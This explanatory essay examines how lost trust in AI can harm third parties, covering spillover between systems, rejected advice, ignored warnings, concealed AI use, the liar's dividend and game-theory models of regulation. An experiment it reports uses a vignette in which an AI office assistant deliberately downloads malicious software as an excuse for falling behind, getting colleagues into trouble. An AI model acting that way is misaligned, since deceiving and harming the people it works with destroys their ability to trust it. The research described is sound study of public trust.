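When one AI system causes a fall in trust, people who have never used that system can be harmed. Suppose a pharmacist uses software that warns her about dangerous drug combinations. She reads that another company's chatbot has given people harmful medical advice, starts to doubt AI in general, and dismisses the next warning from her own software. The warning is correct, and a patient who has never used AI is hospitalized after taking the drugs together.

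Economists call a harm or benefit that falls on outsiders an externality. The chatbot's mistakes harmed the patient's health and damaged the software company's reputation, though neither had any dealings with the chatbot. A loss of trust can also benefit outsiders. If the software's warning had been wrong and the pharmacist's new doubts had led her to look it up, the patient would have benefited.

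To show that falling trust harms people other than the user, researchers need evidence that trust fell, that users then behaved differently, and that this change left someone else worse off. Most studies cover only one or two of these.

### Spillover to other AI systems

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, tested whether people blame AI in general for what one system does. In two online experiments, US adults read about a human or AI office assistant. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and its colleagues got into trouble. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and nothing went wrong. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and its wider group were to behave badly, for example by doing something illegal.

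| Group rated | After the harmless download | After the malicious download |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (experiment 1) | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human personal assistants (experiment 1) | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general (experiment 2) | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general (experiment 2) | 4.05 | 4.15 |

In Manoli and colleagues' first experiment, with 720 people, one assistant's misconduct damaged the reputation of its whole group, whether the assistant was human or AI. In the second, with 684 people, it damaged the reputation of AIs in general but not of humans in general. They call this a double standard and suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans are.

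Participants' opinion of AI changed more than their opinion of humans, but even after reading about the malicious download, they thought AIs in general less likely to behave badly than humans in general. They had known many people and far fewer AI systems, so it was reasonable for one story to change their opinion of AI more. Spillover from one chatbot to another can also be justified, since chatbots from different companies may run on the same model and share its faults.

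*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) had earlier found a similar pattern for mistakes by government AI systems. Across its 13 studies, with 3,724 participants, people generalised an AI's failure more broadly than a human's. Such failures are closer to the pharmacist's case, because AI systems make mistakes far more often than they deliberately act against colleagues.

Neither set of experiments shows that people stop using good systems after a bad one fails. Manoli and colleagues measured moral judgements of an invented assistant, not trust or reliance. Outside the laboratory, people seem to distinguish between products to some extent. In Laughlin's surveys, trust in ChatGPT fell in three countries where trust in Google's Gemini rose.

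If losing trust in one company's product changes how people use other companies' products, companies have too little reason to protect trust. Suppose a hidden product change earns a company $10 million and costs it $6 million in lost customers. It also makes people give up $7 million worth of useful help from other companies' products. The company gains $4 million, but everyone combined, including the company, loses $3 million.

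### Good advice that professionals reject

When a professional rejects good advice from an AI, any harm often falls on a patient, a client or a job applicant. Berger and colleagues' pooled data suggest how common such rejections might be: people switched to the AI's answer in 34% of disagreements where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong.

Suppose doctors behave the same way until a loss of trust cuts these rates to 20% and 10%. They have become more sceptical, but their ability to tell right advice from wrong has hardly changed (d′ is about 0.43 before and 0.44 after). The table shows what happens to 100 patients on whom the doctor and the AI disagree, assuming one of the two is always right.

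| How often the AI is right | Wrong decisions before trust falls | Wrong decisions after |
|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 patients | 52 | 59 |
| 30 of 100 patients | 34 | 31 |

Lower trust harms seven more patients if the AI is usually right in these disagreements, and spares three if it is usually wrong.

A study of teacher recruitment in Ghana shows that ignoring an AI can make real selection decisions worse. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) reports that Awuah and colleagues compared fully automated screening with screening by people who received an AI's recommendations. Automated screening did better because the evaluators ignored the recommendations and went back to their own idiosyncratic grading. Their worse screening presumably harmed capable applicants and the pupils they would have taught.

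However, people can reject good advice without distrusting AI. Irlenbusch describes an experiment by Dargnies and colleagues in which managers often refused to hand hiring decisions to a more efficient algorithm because they overestimated their own ability to choose. They delegated more after seeing feedback on their own mistakes, but explaining how the algorithm weighed applicants' characteristics made no difference. In another experiment, by Ivanova-Stenzel, people also underused human agents who were better at the task than they were. Experienced workers may also avoid relying on AI because they expect to take the blame if it is wrong.

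If overconfidence or fear of blame is the cause, restoring trust in AI would do little to help the applicants. Applicants can also benefit when people reject an AI's advice. Irlenbusch cites research by Wang and colleagues in which people improved loan evaluations by correcting an algorithm's bad recommendations, especially when they had plenty of information about the case.

In medicine, evidence that lost trust harms patients is still missing. Researchers could test this by giving a random half of a hospital's doctors an accurate report of an AI failure elsewhere. They would then record how often each half rejected correct alerts from the hospital's own system, and what happened to the patients.

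### Warnings that people ignore

Parasuraman and Riley noted that people learn to ignore an alarm that has often been false. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, after the fable of the shepherd boy whose neighbours ignore him when a wolf finally comes.

An accurate alarm can still be false most of the time if the danger is rare. If q is the share of cases that are dangerous, h the share of dangerous cases that set off the alarm and f the share of safe cases that do, the chance that an alarm is real is

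q × h / (q × h + (1 − q) × f)

Suppose one in 100 prescriptions contains a dangerous combination, and a pharmacist's software flags 90% of the dangerous prescriptions and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 prescriptions, it flags 90 dangerous ones and 990 safe ones, so only about 8% of its warnings are real. A pharmacist who dismisses every warning will be right 11 times out of 12, but patients will receive the 90 dangerous combinations that the software caught. If the software flagged only 1% of the safe prescriptions, about 48% of its warnings would be real, and she would have good reason to check each one.

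AI companies also warn about dangers from AI itself, and distrust might lead people to dismiss those warnings too. This could harm anyone whom a precaution would have protected. Ball expressed this kind of worry in remarking that the hidden limit on Claude Fable 5 made AI safety look like hype. Many of the dangers are hypothetical or years away, so the public can't count a company's false alarms the way the pharmacist can count her software's, and has to judge the company's motives instead.

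Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. She believes the company would issue a warning 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 30% of the time if it weren't. A warning should then raise her estimate to 25%. If she comes to believe the company would issue a warning 60% of the time even for a harmless model, to attract attention or hold back competitors, the same warning should raise her estimate only to about 14%.

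This gives a reason to expect the effect but isn't evidence of it. Surveys suggest that people can disbelieve AI companies and still worry about AI, and some may worry because they distrust the companies. Distrust could also make people discount a company's claim that its product is safe, which would protect them if the claim were false.

An experiment could separate these possibilities. Some participants would first read about the hidden limit on Fable 5, and others would read about something neutral. All would then read a warning or a reassurance attributed to either an AI company or a university. If reading about Fable 5 also made people dismiss the university's warning, the loss of trust would have spread to a source that had done nothing wrong.

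### Hiding the use of AI

People who admit to using AI may lose other people's trust. Schilke and Reimann (2025) tested this in *The Transparency Dilemma* with tasks ranging from communication to art. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students' trust in a professor dropped 16% when they learned the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

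Companies can also lose business when they disclose their use of AI. Irlenbusch reports a field experiment by Xu and colleagues in which a voice chatbot phoned drivers on a truck-sharing platform. Drivers' response rates fell by 11% when the chatbot said at the start of the call that it was an AI. In an experiment by Friedrichsen and colleagues, listeners valued AI-generated music as much as human-made music until they learned that it was AI-generated.

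These penalties give people a reason to hide their use of AI, but hiding it is also risky. In an article on the University of Arizona's website, Schilke and Reimann write that being found out seems to damage trust even more than disclosure does. If disclosure costs someone d points of trust and exposure costs e points, hiding the use of AI pays as long as

chance of exposure × e < d

Suppose a graphic designer would lose 20 points of a client's trust by telling the client she used AI, and 30 points if she kept quiet and the client found out. She would lose less trust on average by keeping quiet unless the chance of discovery was above two thirds, and clients can seldom tell how a designer made a logo.

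If many designers reason this way, they harm clients, who don't know which work to check more closely, and honest designers, who lose business to those who hide their use of AI. Designers who never use AI may also be suspected of using it. But the experiments measured how people react to disclosure, so they don't show whether the penalty leads anyone to conceal their use of AI. Researchers could test this by letting people choose whether to disclose, varying the penalty at random, and comparing what people say with records of what they did.

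Greater trust in AI might not remove the penalty either. Reimann said the penalty also appeared among people who knew AI well and used it often. They may accept AI's output as accurate but feel that a professor should read the essays himself. In that case, students who lose trust are judging the professor, and they may be right to do so.

### Real evidence dismissed as fake

Because AI can make convincing fake recordings, known as deepfakes, a guilty person can claim that a real one is fake. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron called the benefit of such a claim the liar's dividend. These claims harm voters, victims and anyone else who needs the truth to come out.

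In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a real political scandal, then read a response in which the politician falsely called the story fake. When participants read about the scandal, this response won the politician more support than silence or an apology did. When they saw a video of it, the response mostly didn't raise support, although a version that blamed political opponents had some effect in one of the two video experiments.

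A later experiment found a benefit for video as well. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) tested 182 people in early 2024, most of them German students. Each watched a genuine clip of one of two US politicians slurring a speech, accompanied by a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read either an apology or a false statement that the video was a deepfake.

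| | Apology | Deepfake claim |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership ability, first politician (1 to 7) | 2.97 | 4.39 |
| Leadership ability, second politician | 3.01 | 4.07 |
| Belief that the first video was manipulated (1 to 7) | 4.09 | 5.21 |
| Belief that the second video was manipulated | 3.32 | 4.12 |

The lie clearly served the politicians better than an apology. But the experiment can't show how much the lie helped and how much the apology hurt, because an apology confirms the accusation and no group saw the video without a response. Believing that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings. The rest may have other causes, such as the politician seeming more decisive. People who read the first politician's apology were still unsure on average whether his video was real, rating it 4.09 on a scale where 4 meant undecided, even though he had just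 acknowledged it.

Familiarity may explain the difference between the two results. Grohmann and colleagues point out that half of the videos in the earlier experiments were somewhat familiar to participants, whereas few Germans would have recognised a member of the Connecticut legislature. People may also have become more likely to suspect a deepfake by the time of the later experiment.

In real disputes, people can also consider who is making the claim. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines a case from Sudan in which Ardol, a political figure, dismissed an authentic recording as AI-generated, arguing that voice samples were publicly available. His claim seems to have deceived fewer people than an actual deepfake did. Many who responded cited his reputation or demanded that he stand by his words.

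A false claim can work without convincing anyone, though. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) discusses cases before the International Criminal Court, where a commander might say that a recording of him giving an unlawful order was made by cloning his voice. Even if the judges don't believe him, the claim may help him, for instance because prosecutors have to spend months proving that the recording is real.

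The liar's dividend is only loosely connected to falling trust in AI systems. It depends on people knowing that AI can produce convincing fakes, and someone can know this and still trust a chatbot completely. It poses the greatest risk to trust in recordings and in the media that publish them. Neither Schiff and colleagues nor Grohmann and colleagues found that a false claim lowered general trust in the media. In Grohmann and colleagues' study, people who thought the video was fake tended to trust the media less, but the correlation was weak (−0.20), and the distrust may have come first.

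### Votes against AI projects

Distrust could also lead voters to block AI projects that would have benefited other people, or to demand rules that protect them. There is little evidence for either. When Americans voted against data centres in local ballots in November 2026, opponents cited concerns such as electricity bills and water use. Those concerns would apply however reliable the AI models were, so the votes don't show distrust of the models.

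Support for regulation also extends to heavy users of AI, most of whom thought the government had done too little, according to Annenberg's summer survey. To link distrust to votes, pollsters would have to ask the same people about their trust in AI's answers, their trust in AI companies, local costs and how they voted.

### How distrust can protect other people

Users tend to check too little when others bear part of the loss from a mistake. Suppose the shop owner asks her chatbot whether a snack needs an allergy label. The answer has a 2% chance of being wrong, a mistake would cost her $400, and checking costs $25. Her expected loss is $8, so she doesn't check. If a mistake would also cost her customers $2,000, the total expected loss is 0.02 × $2,400, or $48, and she ought to check.

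Now suppose she distrusts the chatbot more than it deserves and puts the chance of an error at 7%. She therefore estimates her own expected loss at $28, so she checks. Her customers benefit from her excessive distrust. Making her pay for the harm to customers would also lead her to check, without requiring her to be wrong about the chatbot.

Too much trust can also harm people other than the user. In an experiment reported in *Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024), participants were paid according to their decisions, which could also affect others. When they knew that advice came from an AI, they relied on it too much, even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment. This often led to worse outcomes for them and undesired effects on others. The study predates current chatbots, but people still follow bad advice from newer ones. Doctors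 in the 2025 trial in Pakistan did so on written cases, and if the cases had been real, the patients would have borne the consequences.

Reliance on AI can harm a group even when it improves each member's judgement. Irlenbusch cites research by Fügener and colleagues in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but their answers more alike. The average of many independent guesses is often better than any single guess because people's errors partly cancel out. If everyone follows the same AI, they share its errors, which don't cancel out and so can mislead anyone who relies on the group's combined judgement.

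### A model of users, developers and regulators

Careful users may also protect others by changing how developers behave. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, studied this with evolutionary game theory, which assumes that people copy those who are doing better than they are. The game has three kinds of player:

- A user adopts an AI system or doesn't.
- A developer makes a safe system or a cheaper, unsafe one.
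- A regulator pays to enforce safety rules or saves the money.

The next table gives each player's payoff when the user adopts, with most values taken from the paper's simulations. Safety reduces the developer's payoff by 0.5, and enforcement reduces the regulator's by 0.5. Fining an unsafe developer reduces the developer's payoff by 1.5 and the regulator's by another 0.5. Unsafe AI is assumed to reduce the user's payoff by 0.8.

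| Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Doesn't enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | −0.8 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Doesn't enforce | −0.8 | 4 | 4 |

If the user doesn't adopt, nobody earns anything, and anyone who has paid for safety or enforcement loses 0.5.

A developer does better by being safe only if a regulator enforces the rules, but a regulator always does better by not enforcing them, because it gets its funding either way. Regulators therefore stop enforcing, developers stop paying for safety, and users stop adopting AI systems. A larger fine doesn't help if nobody imposes it. Rewarding regulators for each unsafe developer they catch can help for a while, but the rewards end once all developers are safe. Regulators may then enforce the rules less, and unsafe products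 may return.

The result changes if users can see each regulator's record and adopt AI only when that record is good. A regulator that doesn't enforce the rules now earns 0 instead of 4, while one that does still earns 3.5. Regulators therefore do better by enforcing the rules, which makes safety the better choice for developers, and users can adopt AI with confidence. These users reward safe developers indirectly, by judging regulators rather than developers.

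This works only if enforcement is cheap. If it costs 5, a regulator loses money even when every user adopts a safe system, since its funding is only 4. Cautious users can then be worse off than trusting ones, because they may refuse AI that would have been useful even without the safety measures. The model also assumes that users know the regulators' records without having to pay for them.

In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) removed the regulator as a player, let users check the developer directly, and treated trust as checking less often. In their model, some users always adopt a system, some never do, and others stop using it when they find it is unsafe. Developers who sell unsafe systems incur a fixed penalty.

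Their payoffs make it possible to calculate how many careful users are needed. Over ten rounds, a safe developer earns an average of 3.5 per round from each user who adopts. With a penalty of 0.1, an unsafe developer averages 3.9 per round from each user who always adopts, but only 0.39 from each careful user, because careful users leave after the first round.

| Always adopt | Leave if the system is unsafe | Never adopt | Safe developer earns | Unsafe developer earns |
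|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0% | 3.50 | 3.20 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 3.50 | 3.90 |
| 80% | 0% | 20% | 2.70 | 3.12 |

When everyone else always adopts, safe development is more profitable as long as more than about 11% of users are careful. Their checks also protect the other users, which is a positive externality. General distrust can remove this protection, as the third row shows. If the careful users give up on AI altogether, they no longer reward the safe developer, and unsafe development becomes more profitable, which can harm everyone who still uses the product.

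Careful users do the checking but others share the benefit, so careful users are tempted to stop. In Bashir and colleagues' simulations with a weak penalty, developers stayed safe when each check reduced a user's payoff only slightly. When each check reduced it by 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles, because users stopped checking once systems were safe and developers then took advantage. When each check reduced it by 1, adoption collapsed. A user who checks the first three rounds and then a quarter of the rest makes less than half as many checks as one who checks every round, so some trust helps keep the burden of checking manageable.

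Both models show that selective trust can make AI safer for others, but not that it does so in practice. Real users often can't see what they would need to check, as with the original limit on Fable 5, and real developers care about more than the payoffs in the models.

### Strength of the evidence

The table ranks the channels by how well the evidence supports every step from a loss of trust in AI to harm to someone other than the user.

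| Rank and channel | Who might be harmed | Best evidence | Missing link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rejected advice | Patients, applicants, pupils | Worse teacher screening when evaluators ignored an AI | Whether distrust was the reason |
| 2. Spillover | Other developers and their users | Experiments in which one AI's failure or misconduct lowered opinions of others | Whether people stop using good systems |
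| 3. Liar's dividend | Voters, victims | Experiments in which false claims helped politicians | Whether distrust of AI systems plays a part |
| 4. Concealment | Clients, honest competitors | Lower trust in people who disclose AI use | Whether they hide it as a result |
| 5. Weakened warnings | People whom precautions would protect | False alarms in older automation | Whether distrust of AI companies has the same effect |
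| 6. Politics | People who would benefit from blocked projects | Opinion polls | Whether distrust changes votes |

The order of the first three is debatable. Rejected advice comes first because the study in Ghana measured the quality of decisions about other people. The experiments on the liar's dividend are larger and more direct than the study of teacher screening, but they start from a politician's lie rather than a loss of trust in AI.

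Overreliance would rank at least as high as any of these channels because Klingbeil and colleagues directly measured its effects on third parties. A campaign to raise trust in AI could therefore harm the patients and applicants it was meant to help, unless people also became better at telling good advice from bad.
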